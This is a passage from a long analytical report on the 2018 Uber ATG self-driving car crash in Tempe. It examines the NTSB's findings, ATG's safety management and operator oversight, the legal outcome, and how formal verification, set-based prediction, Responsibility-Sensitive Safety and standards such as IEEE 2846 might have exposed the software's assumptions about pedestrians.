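Evidence about the crash site is weaker. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of road, but the NTSB does not report how many of them crossed it. ATG also could not have known those figures in March. The crash history for the area listed no pedestrian deaths or injuries in ten years.

The layout of the road was a better warning. Besides the brick pattern that looked like a path, the median had four signs against crossing, which suggests that someone expected people to cross there. Two of the signs faced the northbound lanes. ATG's mapping vehicles recorded signage along the route, so the company may have had these signs in its map. The NTSB does not report whether the map included them, or whether the software could have used them.

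National statistics also made a crossing like Herzberg's foreseeable. In a statement attached to the final report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg noted that nearly 75 percent of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70 percent happen between intersections. At least about 45 percent must therefore happen in both conditions, so crossing between intersections after dark was one of the most common ways for a pedestrian to die. Landsberg took the figures from an NTSB study published six months after the crash, but anyone planning to test cars at night could have found similar ones earlier.

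ATG therefore knew that people cross roads midblock. The evidence that it knew how its software would respond to them is less direct. The software had a rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, so the engineers must have considered such people, and they probably knew that the software did not assign these pedestrians a goal of crossing the road. Nothing in the NTSB's reports indicates that the engineers foresaw how repeatedly reclassifying an object would make this problem worse.

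### How ATG managed safety

ATG had more than 1,000 employees at the time of the crash, but no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations also had those duties but had no experience in safety management. According to the NTSB, ATG also had no formal safety plan that set out who was responsible for assessing risk.

According to the NTSB's operations report, ATG did have a technical team called System Safety, so the gap was in operational safety, meaning how ATG ran its test drives. Instead of a formal plan, the company relied on Uber's general values, which included "We do the right thing. Period." and "We make bold bets." These could not help an engineer decide whether a missing crossing goal was acceptable at 45 mph.

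The NTSB compared ATG's practices with a safety management system, a framework used in aviation and other transport industries. An organisation with such a system sets safety policies, assesses risks and chooses controls for them, checks that the controls work, and trains its staff. Under such a system, ATG would have had to estimate how often its cars would encounter pedestrians crossing midblock and how its software would respond, and then decide what should protect the pedestrian if the software failed. In practice, ATG relied on the operator for that protection, so it would also have had to check whether operators were watching the road.

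Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras and found 18 operators who had broken the company's phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine, although its disciplinary rules at the time of the crash called for dismissing anyone who used a phone while operating a test vehicle. The actual number of violations may have been much higher, because ATG usually checked the video only after someone had reported a possible violation. It kept no record of checks that turned up no violations, so the rate of violations can't be calculated from these cases.

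ATG knew that people cross midblock, and it also knew that some of the operators it relied on to protect those people were using their phones. It nevertheless removed the second operator in the autumn of 2017, while it was finding these violations.

ATG enforced other policies unevenly too. Its rules required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but the operator took neither. The NTSB found no sign that drugs or alcohol had affected her, so the missing tests did not contribute to the crash. But they suggest that ATG's written rules were not a reliable guide to what its staff did.

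### Releasing software to public roads

A company that knows its software has gaps can test each new version on a track before using it on public roads. The NTSB's operations report does not describe ATG's rules for such testing in March 2018. According to the report, the company's internal audit recommended after the crash that ATG expand its set of track tests and "consistently require" software to pass them before road testing, and that it do the same for offline tests. The audit also called for guidelines on how, when and where to use public roads.

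Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, draws on the operations report and Uber's own safety review to conclude that new software could reach public roads without passing a defined set of track tests. The word "consistently" supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that ATG seems to have had track tests but did not always require software to pass them before release.

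ATG also used motorised dummies to teach operators to look for people away from crosswalks, and it could have sent the same dummies across the road in front of a car driving itself. The NTSB does not report whether ATG ever tried this. One trial using a dummy without a bicycle might not have exposed the problem, since the software could predict a crossing for someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian. A dummy pushing a bicycle at night would have been a much harder test.

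Press reports that Macrae reviewed describe a programme with more incidents than it could study. In the three weeks before the crash, the cars reportedly needed a disengagement every one to three miles. In the month before the crash, a vehicle was damaged almost every other day. ATG reportedly took several days to review some serious near misses, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. An experienced manager warned that the fleet had outgrown the resources for analysing such events.

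Much of this reporting relied on company insiders and internal documents, and the NTSB did not confirm the figures. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, as the NTSB says of the annual disengagement reports California requires, citing a 2019 paper by the safety engineers Philip Koopman and Beth Osyk. A company can improve its figures by letting the software carry on in doubtful situations, while a more cautious company that hands control back early will look worse. The backlog of unreviewed near misses is more revealing, because a company cannot learn from events it hasn't examined.

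The same press reports suggest a commercial reason for some of ATG's choices. The company reportedly aimed to launch a driverless taxi service by the end of 2018, and its leaders wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive on a test drive. According to Macrae's account of these reports, ATG set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in November 2017, and removed the software's emergency braking a few days later.

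This is compatible with the concern about false alarms that ATG described to investigators, because needless hard braking is uncomfortable and unsafe. One operator reportedly suffered a mild concussion in late 2017 from a car's frequent braking and swerving. But if the timing in the press reports is right, passenger comfort probably influenced the decision.

### The objection to the closed-world reading

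The NTSB treated the missing crossing goal as a risk ATG had anticipated, formally finding that the company "did not adequately manage the anticipated safety risk" of its software's limitations. In the analysis behind this finding, the NTSB is less definite about what ATG had anticipated. It states that midblock crossings "should be" an anticipated risk when testing in a city, which sets a standard for a competent company. The training course shows that ATG had recognised the hazard and, to that extent, met the standard.

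The main objection to calling the crash a closed-world failure is that ATG knew about midblock crossings. It sent cars onto public roads with software that covered this hazard poorly, and with too few other safeguards to protect a pedestrian when the software failed. The label suggests that the software's makers overlooked a possibility, and so draws attention to the list of things the software could represent.

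The two views also lead to different remedies. Someone who blames the software's assumptions would add the missing goal and look for similar omissions. The NTSB reasoned that software under development will always have gaps, so the danger of any one gap depends on the other layers of protection, such as independent automatic braking and a second operator. These layers can also help with hazards that nobody has thought to add to the model. Extending the model helps only with omissions that someone has noticed, and ATG's engineers had probably noticed this one.

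### Knowledge outside the software

A good reply to this objection is that Reiter's closed-world assumption concerns what a database contains, not what its owners know. If a flight is missing from an airline's database, a clerk who knows the flight exists can help a customer only by being there to correct the database's answer.

ATG's knowledge of midblock crossings was in its training course and its operators' experience, but the car planned its movements from the software's predictions. During a trip, only the operator could apply that knowledge. With Volvo's automatic emergency braking off, nothing corrected the software's assumptions when the operator looked down.

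Operators could also report problems to the engineers who could change the software, but this was slower. They tagged events on the tablet and attended a debriefing of 10 to 15 minutes after each shift. One tagging category was an unusual action by the ADS, such as a wrong response to a situation it should have been able to handle. It is unclear whether a midblock crossing counted as such a situation. If the pedestrian waited for the car to pass, there may also have been nothing unusual to tag, even if the software had predicted the wrong path, because the car would have driven on in the same way if the prediction had been right.

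Macrae describes weaknesses in communication between operators and developers and finds no sign that ATG closely studied its encounters with people crossing midblock. The NTSB does not report how many of these encounters the operators tagged.

The reply's claim that the software had no way to represent the hazard is an exaggeration, since a steady pedestrian label would have allowed a crossing path. More importantly, the software's assumptions explain why the car did not slow down for Herzberg, but not why ATG let a car with those assumptions drive at 45 mph, supervised by one person whom ATG rarely checked. That was a management decision, and the NTSB's account explains it better.

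### The operator as the probable cause

The NTSB ranked the operator's inattention above ATG's failings, but this ranking does not divide blame between them. Under NTSB regulations, the agency's investigations do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

The NTSB does not explain why it put the operator first in assigning the cause, and some of its evidence supports that order and some counts against it. She held a valid licence, had completed the training, understood how the ADS worked and showed no sign of fatigue. She had agreed in writing to follow ATG's rules for operating its vehicles, and investigators saw posters against phone use beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe. This evidence suggests that she knew what her job required and chose not to do it.

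But the NTSB also wrote that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, which ATG should have taken into account. If people inevitably lose vigilance in this kind of work, as Green argues, naming the operator as the cause amounts to blaming her for a limit that all people share.

Green's criticism is a strong argument against ATG's design but a weaker defence of this operator, because streaming a television show goes beyond a loss of vigilance and ATG had explicitly forbidden phone use. But she was far from the only operator to break that rule, given the 18 earlier violations.

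Landsberg did not choose between them in his statement. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and criticised the operator, the pedestrian, ATG and the federal regulator in turn. The NTSB found that Herzberg was impaired, based on the methamphetamine in her blood, but acknowledged that pedestrians "regularly cross streets outside a crosswalk" whether or not they are impaired. Her impairment may explain why she crossed in front of an approaching car, but it does not make a midblock crossing any less foreseeable for the company testing there.

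### Accident models and the choice of cause

The cause that investigators identify depends partly on the method they use. In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues used the Tempe crash to compare eight methods of analysing accidents, for a project on setting up a road collision investigation branch in the United Kingdom. With older methods, such as fault tree analysis, investigators break an accident into component events and look for the part that failed. Stanton and colleagues say these methods tend to emphasise human error. With newer methods, investigators look for interacting decisions throughout a system, including those of managers and governments.

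Stanton and colleagues judged the methods by how many levels of a system they cover, how well they fit seven principles of accident causation, how methodologically sound they are and how practical they are. They recommended AcciMap, which sets out contributing factors on levels from equipment and surroundings up to government policy. Only AcciMap and STAMP-CAST covered all six levels, and AcciMap satisfied six of the seven principles, more than any other method.

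The comparison somewhat favours AcciMap. Jens Rasmussen, the safety researcher who devised it, also formulated the seven principles, and Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that it unsurprisingly does well on them. They also rated the methods' practicality themselves. Because AcciMap has no built-in scheme for classifying factors, two analysts may produce different maps of the same crash.

The one principle AcciMap missed is that a system can drift from safe to unsafe over time under economic and other pressures. This gap is serious for Tempe because ATG went from two operators to one to put more cars on the road, and a map of the night of the crash would show the single operator but not the change. An analyst would have to add that history separately.

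The ranking shows which methods can include ATG's management and Arizona's regulation alongside the operator, though it does not measure how much each contributed to Herzberg's death. It suggests that an analysis may blame only the operator because of the method it uses, rather than because evidence of other causes is lacking.

### Five domains of risk

Macrae built a new framework from the evidence about this one crash, whereas Stanton and colleagues compared existing methods. Macrae analysed 48 documents: 18 from the NTSB, seven from Uber, including its safety reviews, and 23 press reports. Macrae labelled every relevant factor in each document, grouped the labels into broader concepts, and then compared these with existing theories of accidents. This produced 24 patterns in five domains.

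| Domain | What it covers | Example from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | How failures spread between parts of a system | Wrong classes led to wrong predicted paths, which delayed any response |
| Organisational | How people detect and correct failures | ATG had no safety management system |
| Technological | What the equipment can and cannot do | The software gave no crossing goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks |
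| Epistemic | What people know about the system and how they learn | ATG did not closely study its encounters with people crossing midblock |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits | Managers focused on the number of miles driven |

Of these domains, the midblock crossing falls under two, as a limit of the software in the technological domain and as a failure to learn from experience in the epistemic domain. In Macrae's framework, the gap in the software and the company's failure to act on what its operators had seen are connected parts of the same problem, so the closed-world reading and the NTSB's are compatible.

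Macrae also writes that ATG "largely overlooked" the hazard of people crossing the street. That claim is hard to reconcile with the operators' training, although it fairly describes how ATG handled the hazard elsewhere.

The framework does not rank its 24 patterns, so a reader cannot tell which mattered most. Macrae calls it provisional because it rests on a single case. Hindsight is another problem, because documents written to explain a fatal crash concentrate on failures. A similar search through the records of a company that had not killed anyone might turn up many of the same patterns. Without that comparison, the framework cannot show that these patterns made ATG more dangerous than its competitors.

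### A model of responsibility

*What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) analyses the crash by asking who was responsible for what. It warns that a human operator can become a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for the output of an AI system they did not create and may not fully understand. It proposes preventing this by recording the responsibilities of everyone involved, preferably before anything goes wrong.

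Their basic formula is "Actor(A) is responsible for Occurrence(O)", where the occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. "Responsible" can have four meanings. Role responsibility comes from the duties of a job, causal responsibility from having helped to bring something about, legal responsibility from the law, and moral responsibility from deserving praise or blame. An actor can be responsible in one sense but not another. For example, an employer may be legally responsible for something it did not cause, and a person can help to cause harm without deserving blame.

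Ryan and colleagues then draw a diagram linking the actors, their tasks and the resources they need, and look for weaknesses, such as a task that nobody is responsible for or one that the person who should do it never heard about. They tried the method retrospectively on the Tempe crash and prospectively on a medical system that predicts complications of diabetes.

The operator was supposed to watch for pedestrians, and her failure to do so helped cause the crash. The software also helped cause it, but software can't deserve blame. ATG's management was responsible for deciding whether one operator was enough protection against the software's known gap in handling midblock crossings. The NTSB's evidence suggests that no one was clearly assigned this decision, because the company had no operational safety manager and no plan for who should make such decisions.

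This kind of model cannot determine how much blame each party deserves, and it depends on accurate information about who was supposed to do what. Its advantage over the NTSB's ranking is that it does not require putting one cause first. Ryan and colleagues also reject the suggestion that unclear responsibility might be welcome because it spares individuals from unfair blame. The Arizona court case supports them, since unclear responsibility did not spare the operator.

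### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. The criminal case went to Sheila Polk, county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County, because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 Polk announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not give detailed reasons, but recommended further expert analysis of what the operator should have been able to see.

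The case against the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, then returned to Maricopa County. A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in August 2020, nine months after the NTSB adopted its report. Her lawyers argued that the software was defective and that Uber had created the danger. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

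Vasquez was the only person convicted over Herzberg's death, which fits the idea of a liability sink. No court tried ATG, so the outcome does not show that the courts considered its conduct acceptable. It was also much easier to build a case against Vasquez, because there was video of her looking down and records of a television show streaming on her account, while the company's failings were spread over many decisions. Because of her plea, no jury weighed her distraction against the defects in the software.

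### What became of the NTSB's recommendations

The NTSB made six recommendations in November 2019. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that sets vehicle safety standards, and one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state and local officials.

| Recipient | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads |
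| NHTSA | Evaluate these reports continually, including how companies monitor their operators |
| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before the state grants a permit |
| Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators | Tell all states about the crash and encourage them to take the same two steps as Arizona |
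| ATG | Complete its safety management system |

These recommendations were all about who should assess the risks of testing, and when. None was for ATG or anyone else to add a particular goal or class to driving software. This focus follows from the NTSB's view that gaps in developmental software are normal and that the surrounding protection has to allow for them.

NHTSA already invited companies to submit self-assessments, but it neither required nor evaluated them. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, although 62 held permits to test in California. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Those reports reach the agency after a crash, whereas the NTSB had asked for a review of safety plans. In January 2025 NHTSA proposed a national programme to review and oversee vehicles with automated driving systems,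 but participation would be voluntary.

ATG expected to take until 2024 to complete its safety management system, but Uber sold the division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles, in a deal that closed in January 2021.

Arizona had not changed its testing rules when the NTSB completed its report. A company with an operator in the car could still test there without applying to the state, as ATG had. In July 2018, Pennsylvania published guidance under which a company testing above 25 mph needs either a second person in the front of the car or enhanced training for a single operator. State officials told investigators that the crash had strongly influenced this guidance. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies then testing in Pennsylvania had applied, and all used two operators.

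## Whether formal verification would have exposed the assumptions

All of these measures use people and reviews to compensate for gaps that developers expect in their software. Engineers can also look for the gaps directly through formal verification, in which they build a mathematical model of a system and either prove that it can never break a stated requirement or find a case in which it does. A proof covers every situation the model allows, whereas a track test covers only the situations that someone has set up, so formal verification seems well suited to finding an assumption that nobody had noticed.

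The requirements come in two forms, which *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) calls safety ("bad things never happen") and liveness (good things eventually happen). A driving system needs both, because a car could avoid hitting pedestrians by staying parked and never reaching its destination.

### What a proof covers

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) uses S for the system, E for its environment and Φ for the requirement. A proof then establishes

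S ∥ E ⊨ Φ,

which means that S, running in E, always satisfies Φ. For a self-driving car, E is a model of the road and everyone on it. If a person on a real road does something that E excludes, the proof does not apply to that moment, even if it contains no mistake.

The driving software already has its own environment model, and E is a second one, written for the proof. If the same engineers write both, they can easily leave the same thing out of each. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* describes mismatches between the formal model and the assumptions from earlier stages of the design as the most significant barrier to certification.

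Making the environment E as broad as possible doesn't solve the problem. According to *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021), engineers rarely document their environment assumptions fully, and an environment that is too general produces failures that could never happen in practice. Engineers therefore have good reason to narrow E, but each time they do, they may exclude a real hazard.

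### A road on which the car never hits anyone

Picture a one-way road that is two lanes wide and ten squares long, with a crosswalk over square 8. The car drives in the right lane. In each one-second step it either moves forward one square or waits, and at the same time a person may move one square sideways. The environment model contains two assumptions:

- Pedestrians enter the road only at the crosswalk and walk straight across.
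- "Other" objects never move.

The car waits if the next square of its lane is occupied, or if that square is the crosswalk and a pedestrian is beside it. Otherwise it moves. The requirement is that the car never moves into a square that a person occupies at the end of the same step.

The proof that the car never hits anyone is short. Suppose the car hits someone as it moves into square n. If that person was already in square n when the step began, the car would have waited. If the person stepped in from the side, the crosswalk assumption means that n is 8, and the car would have waited because a pedestrian was beside the crosswalk square. Anything labelled "other" cannot have moved in during the step, so it was already there, and again the car would have waited.

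A model checker, a program that works through every state of a model, would reach the same result. With one pedestrian and at most one "other" object, the car has 10 possible positions, the pedestrian 4 (two kerbs and two lanes) and the object 21 (twenty squares or absent), so there are at most 840 combinations.

If the model also allows one pedestrian to cross at square 5, the requirement can fail in a single step, even though the car's software is unchanged. The car starts in square 4 and the pedestrian starts in the left lane, beside square 5. Because square 5 is empty and is not the crosswalk, the car moves forward. The pedestrian steps sideways in the same step, and both end up in square 5. A model checker would print this sequence as a counterexample.

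Dropping the assumption about "other" objects has an even worse effect, because the car can then hit people at the crosswalk too. It no longer waits for a person beside the crosswalk if it has labeled them "other", even though that person can move.

Both assumptions are simpler than ATG's actual rules, under which a steady pedestrian label could lead to a midblock crossing path. But the example shows that ATG could have used a proof to find out what its software would do when a pedestrian crossed midblock, though only if someone had already thought to include such a crossing in E.

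An environment model based on the training course that ATG gave its vehicle operators would have included a crossing like Herzberg's. The NTSB's reports do not mention any formal verification at ATG.

### What a verifier could have caught without the crossing

Some faults contradict basic physics, so a verifier can find them without knowing where people cross. A tracked object's estimated velocity v should not change faster between two readings than a real object could speed up or slow down:

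|v(k+1) − v(k)| ≤ a_max × Δt.

If a_max is 9 m/s², the Volvo's deceleration under hard braking, and the readings are a tenth of a second apart, velocity can change by at most 0.9 m/s between readings. Herzberg was walking at about 1.7 m/s by the straight-line estimate. When the software changed her label and predicted a static path, it in effect reduced her speed to zero from one reading to the next, a deceleration of 17 m/s². That is nearly twice what the Volvo's brakes could achieve. Any moving object, including an ordinary car, would break the rule when its label changed.

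This check still depends on an assumption about the classifier. If the engineers assume that it always gives the right label, no label ever changes in the model, and the software passes. They have to model a classifier that can change the label it gives an object.

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) offers a systematic way to do this. The method leaves the neural network out of the proof and calculates the weakest assumption about its outputs, the one that rules out as little as possible, under which the rest of the system still meets the requirement. For ATG's design, with midblock crossings allowed, the assumption might have been that anyone walking toward the car's lane must keep the label "pedestrian" from well before the last moment the car could stop. Engineers could then have checked this assumption against the labels in their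 recorded drives.

Model checking needs a model with a finite set of states, and ATG's full software would have been far too large to check exhaustively. The fault was in the label changes and the prediction rules, and a model of only those parts might have been small enough to check.

Engineers can also check assumptions while the car is driving. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* recommends choosing assumptions that the system can monitor efficiently at run time. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) combines a design-time proof with such a monitor, but it doesn't cover obstacles that cross the system's path, which it leaves to future work.

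In Tempe, the assumption that "other" objects stay still would have been easy to monitor. In the half second after the lidar first labelled Herzberg "other", she walked nearly 3 feet, probably enough to distinguish movement from measurement error, and the car was still almost 300 feet away. The assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks would have been much harder to monitor, because the software would first have had to recognise a pedestrian.

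### Keeping the motion estimate when the label changes

A more direct remedy is to estimate an object's motion and its class separately. The software stores a position and velocity, which it updates from the sensors, and a probability for each class. With each reading, it updates the class probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(class | reading) ∝ P(reading | class) × P(class).

Suppose the software has been tracking an object it classified as probably a vehicle, and a new lidar reading shows something thin with wheels. The numbers in the table are invented but plausible. The last column gives the chance that an object of each class, moving sideways at walking pace, will continue into the car's lane.

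| Class | Probability before | Chance of this reading | Probability after | Chance of entering the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Bicycle | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

The most likely class flips from vehicle to bicycle. The velocity has its own update. If the old estimate was 1.7 m/s sideways, the new measurement is 1.9 and the software gives new measurements a weight of 0.2, the result is

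1.7 + 0.2 × (1.9 − 1.7) = 1.74 m/s.

No class appears in this formula, so the flip has no effect on the velocity.

Multiplying each class's probability by that class's chance of entering the lane, then adding the results, gives an overall chance of entry of about 32 percent before the reading and 44 percent after it. "Pedestrian" is not the most likely class at either point, but both figures are high enough to justify slowing down.

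ATG's later decision to keep the tracking history when an object's class changed achieved part of this. In a mailing-list discussion of the crash, *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* (2019), the Honeywell engineer Kevin Driscoll went further. He proposed that, for now, a car needs only two classes: things that pose a collision hazard, and things such as plastic bags that it can safely hit. This would have been enough for Herzberg, who was already moving toward the car's lane. It would do less for a person standing at the kerb and about to step out, because the person's class gives a warning that their velocity does not.

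Probabilities can also hide a closed-world assumption. If an engineer sets the chance of a crossing to zero for every class, no sensor reading can raise it, because Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence by zero. Even sensible probabilities give the planner only an estimate of the risk. *I Know You Can't See Me* (2021), a paper on road users hidden from the car, notes that probabilistic methods do not allow safety guarantees. To guarantee safety, the planner must account for unlikely movements as well as likely ones.

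### Bounding where an object could go

In set-based prediction, the software calculates every place an object could reach, without choosing the likeliest path. In the simplest version, an object at position p₀ with a top speed of v_max could, after t seconds, be anywhere in the set

{ p : |p − p₀| ≤ v_max × t }.

This is a circle that grows with time. The planner may follow a path only if the car can always avoid the circle or stop before reaching it. The object's intentions and class don't matter as long as v_max is high enough.

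At 5.2 seconds before impact, when the lidar first detected Herzberg, the straight-line estimate puts her 21 feet, or 6.4 metres, from the Volvo's lane. Assume only that an unknown object may move at up to 2 m/s, a brisk walk. It could reach the lane in

6.4 ÷ 2 = 3.2 seconds.

The Volvo was about 5 seconds away, so the first lidar reading was enough to show a possible collision, even without a tracking history or a classification of the object.

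The planner could have waited to brake for as long as the car was still able to stop. Within ATG's original braking limits, the Volvo needed about 42 metres to stop, and it came within that distance of the point of impact roughly 2.3 seconds before the crash. By then Herzberg was about 1.4 metres from the lane and could have entered it in 0.7 seconds, so the planner would have had to brake.

A bag lying where the lidar first detected her would still have been 6.4 metres away. Even if it had started moving at 2 m/s, it could not have reached the lane before the car passed, so the car could have driven on. By waiting, the planner can distinguish a walking person from a stationary bag using only their positions. ATG's rule for "other" objects did not do this.

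### Traffic rules as assumptions

The set-based approach to traffic owes much to Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. Koschi, Pek and colleagues extended it to pedestrians, for whom no such method existed. They restrict the sets using limits on how people move, the surroundings and traffic rules. A rule that pedestrians stay off the road between crosswalks makes the sets much smaller, but it brings back the assumption behind the failure in Tempe. Because pedestrians often ignore traffic rules, Koschi and colleagues designed the constraints to adapt and include such behaviour.

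The group's prediction tool, described in CommonRoad's *SPOT*, works in a similar way. It starts by assuming that everyone follows the rules. When it detects a violation, it removes the assumption for that road user alone, which enlarges the set of places that person could reach.

This would have suited Herzberg's case, since she was already about 12 feet into the roadway at the first lidar reading. But the software can detect that someone has broken a pedestrian rule only if it has classified them as a pedestrian, and a vehicle in a turn lane breaks no rule. SPOT's sets for vehicles do allow for arbitrary lane changes, so even with Herzberg mislabeled as a vehicle, the set might have extended into the Volvo's lane. For an object of unknown class, the cautious choice is to assume that no traffic rules constrain it.

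The guarantee also depends on the rules. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) prove what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other people obey traffic rules. Their software checks each planned path while the car is driving and keeps a fallback manoeuvre ready. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) likewise include all "acceptable" behaviour by visible and hidden road users in their predictions.

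Arizona law required Herzberg to yield, so a strict reading of legal safety would not cover her crossing. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes the Munich group's earlier work as leaving out behaviour for which the other road user would be solely to blame. A car proven safe in this way could still hit someone like Herzberg. The proof would cover her only if the software detected the violation in time and enlarged the set of positions it predicted she could reach.

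### The cost of caution

A bound that covers more people also makes the car react to more harmless objects. How many more depends on the assumed top speed and on how hard the car is allowed to brake. The table gives the greatest distance from the lane at which an unknown object could still get in front of a car travelling at 44.6 mph after it is too late for the car to stop.

| Assumed top speed | Hard braking (42 m to stop) | Gentle braking at 3 m/s² (66 m to stop) |
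|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 4.2 m | 6.6 m |
| 4.6 m/s | 9.7 m | 15 m |
| 12.4 m/s | 26 m | 41 m |

The two higher speeds are maximums for people crossing illegally at intersections. They come from a literature review that IEEE (2022) summarises in a presentation on its standard for assumptions about road users. The review also gives average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 m/s for people at crosswalks, so a limit of 2 m/s covers most walkers but not someone running.

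With gentle braking, the set-based planner has to treat the bag as a threat even under the 2 m/s limit, because it must decide earlier, when a person would still have time to walk 6.4 metres. It can ignore the bag only if it is allowed to brake hard for Herzberg. With a 4.6 m/s limit and gentle braking, the planner would have to slow for unidentified objects on the nearest part of the median, which began about 10 metres from the Volvo's lane.

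People standing at the kerb are a bigger problem. On a street like North Mill Avenue but with a sidewalk, a pedestrian could stand 4 feet from the car's lane and, moving at 2 m/s, enter it in 0.6 seconds. Even if its brakes reached 7 m/s² instantly, the car could pass at no more than about 19 mph if it had to be able to stop in time. On a busy street it would have to drive very slowly. A more detailed model that included the time a person takes to reach 2 m/s would allow somewhat higher speeds.

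In a crowd, the sets or the uncertain predictions can cover every path forward, so the robot stops. The roboticists Trautman and Krause named this the "freezing robot" problem. They addressed it by modeling how people and robots make room for each other, which lets the robot move but adds the assumption that people will cooperate.

A strict set-based planner might have produced many more of the false alarms that led ATG to introduce action suppression. *I Know You Can't See Me* describes the same difficulty with planners that allow for hidden vehicles. Engineers have to tune these planners so that the car is provably safe but not so conservative that it disrupts traffic.

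In a university press release (TUM, 2020), Althoff reported a better result, saying that the group's safety module caused no loss of driving performance in simulations that closely reflected everyday traffic. The developers ran these simulations themselves. Legal safety also doesn't require the car to prepare in advance for most illegal behaviour, so the traffic-rule assumptions partly explain the result. Later work, such as *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (2026), also uses narrower sets, in this case by taking direction into account.

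### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers accept that a car cannot allow for everything and try to state exactly what it does allow for. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin with a car closely surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can guarantee that none of them will hit it, so absolute safety is impossible. They argue that "driving becomes impossible" if a driver must plan for the extreme worst case.

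Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. Its rule against hitting someone from behind requires a following distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B.

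Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2 m/s² and b = 5 m/s². The distance is about 49 metres if B is 10 m/s², and about 44 metres if B is 8 m/s². A regulator who thinks cars can brake harder than 8 m/s² can see which number to dispute. Germany's rules for automated vehicles allow developers to assume 10 m/s², according to the IEEE presentation.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that cars following the RSS model do not collide. The proof covers only longitudinal motion, which is motion along the road. Herzberg was walking across the road, so the proof would not have applied to her.

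RSS as a whole is broader, with other rules that include giving way even to someone who wrongly takes the right of way, and avoiding any accident that the car can avoid without causing another. Both would favour braking for Herzberg. But they can take effect only once the software recognises that she may enter the lane, and ATG's software did not recognise this in time.

### IEEE 2846

The IEEE 2846 standard, which the engineering association IEEE published in April 2022, generalizes the practice of stating assumptions. It lists a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about how other road users may behave in certain scenarios. Most are limits, such as a maximum sideways speed, whose values the developer chooses. A separate recommended practice, IEEE (2024), gives advice on choosing and checking these values.

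The assumptions have to cover what is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as being technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". Midblock crossings in Tempe met this definition because several of ATG's vehicle operators had encountered them.

The standard's scenarios fit Herzberg less well. The scenario for pedestrians and cyclists crossing the road places them in, near or entering a crosswalk. It allows for rule-breaking, such as crossing against a signal, but the nearest crosswalk to Herzberg was 380 feet away. In another scenario, the car drives next to someone who stays in a separate path, as ATG's software predicted Herzberg would for most of the last four seconds. Even there, the developer must assume a maximum sideways speed for a cyclist. Herzberg's steady walk across the lane would probably have exceeded any limit chosen for a cyclist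 riding straight ahead, so a monitor could have flagged it.

IEEE describes its scenarios as building blocks, not an exhaustive list, and its *Standard for Assumptions in Safety-Related Models for Automated Driving Systems Amendment* adds more scenarios and road users. However, the working group explains in IEEE's *WG* that the standard still does not cover errors in perception and prediction. It therefore would not have covered the misclassification or the history resets, even if it had listed midblock crossings.

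### What ISO 21448 requires

The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, a subject ISO (2022) calls the "safety of the intended functionality". The current edition dates from June 2022 and replaced a preliminary document from 2019, so neither existed at the time of the crash. A second edition had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*.

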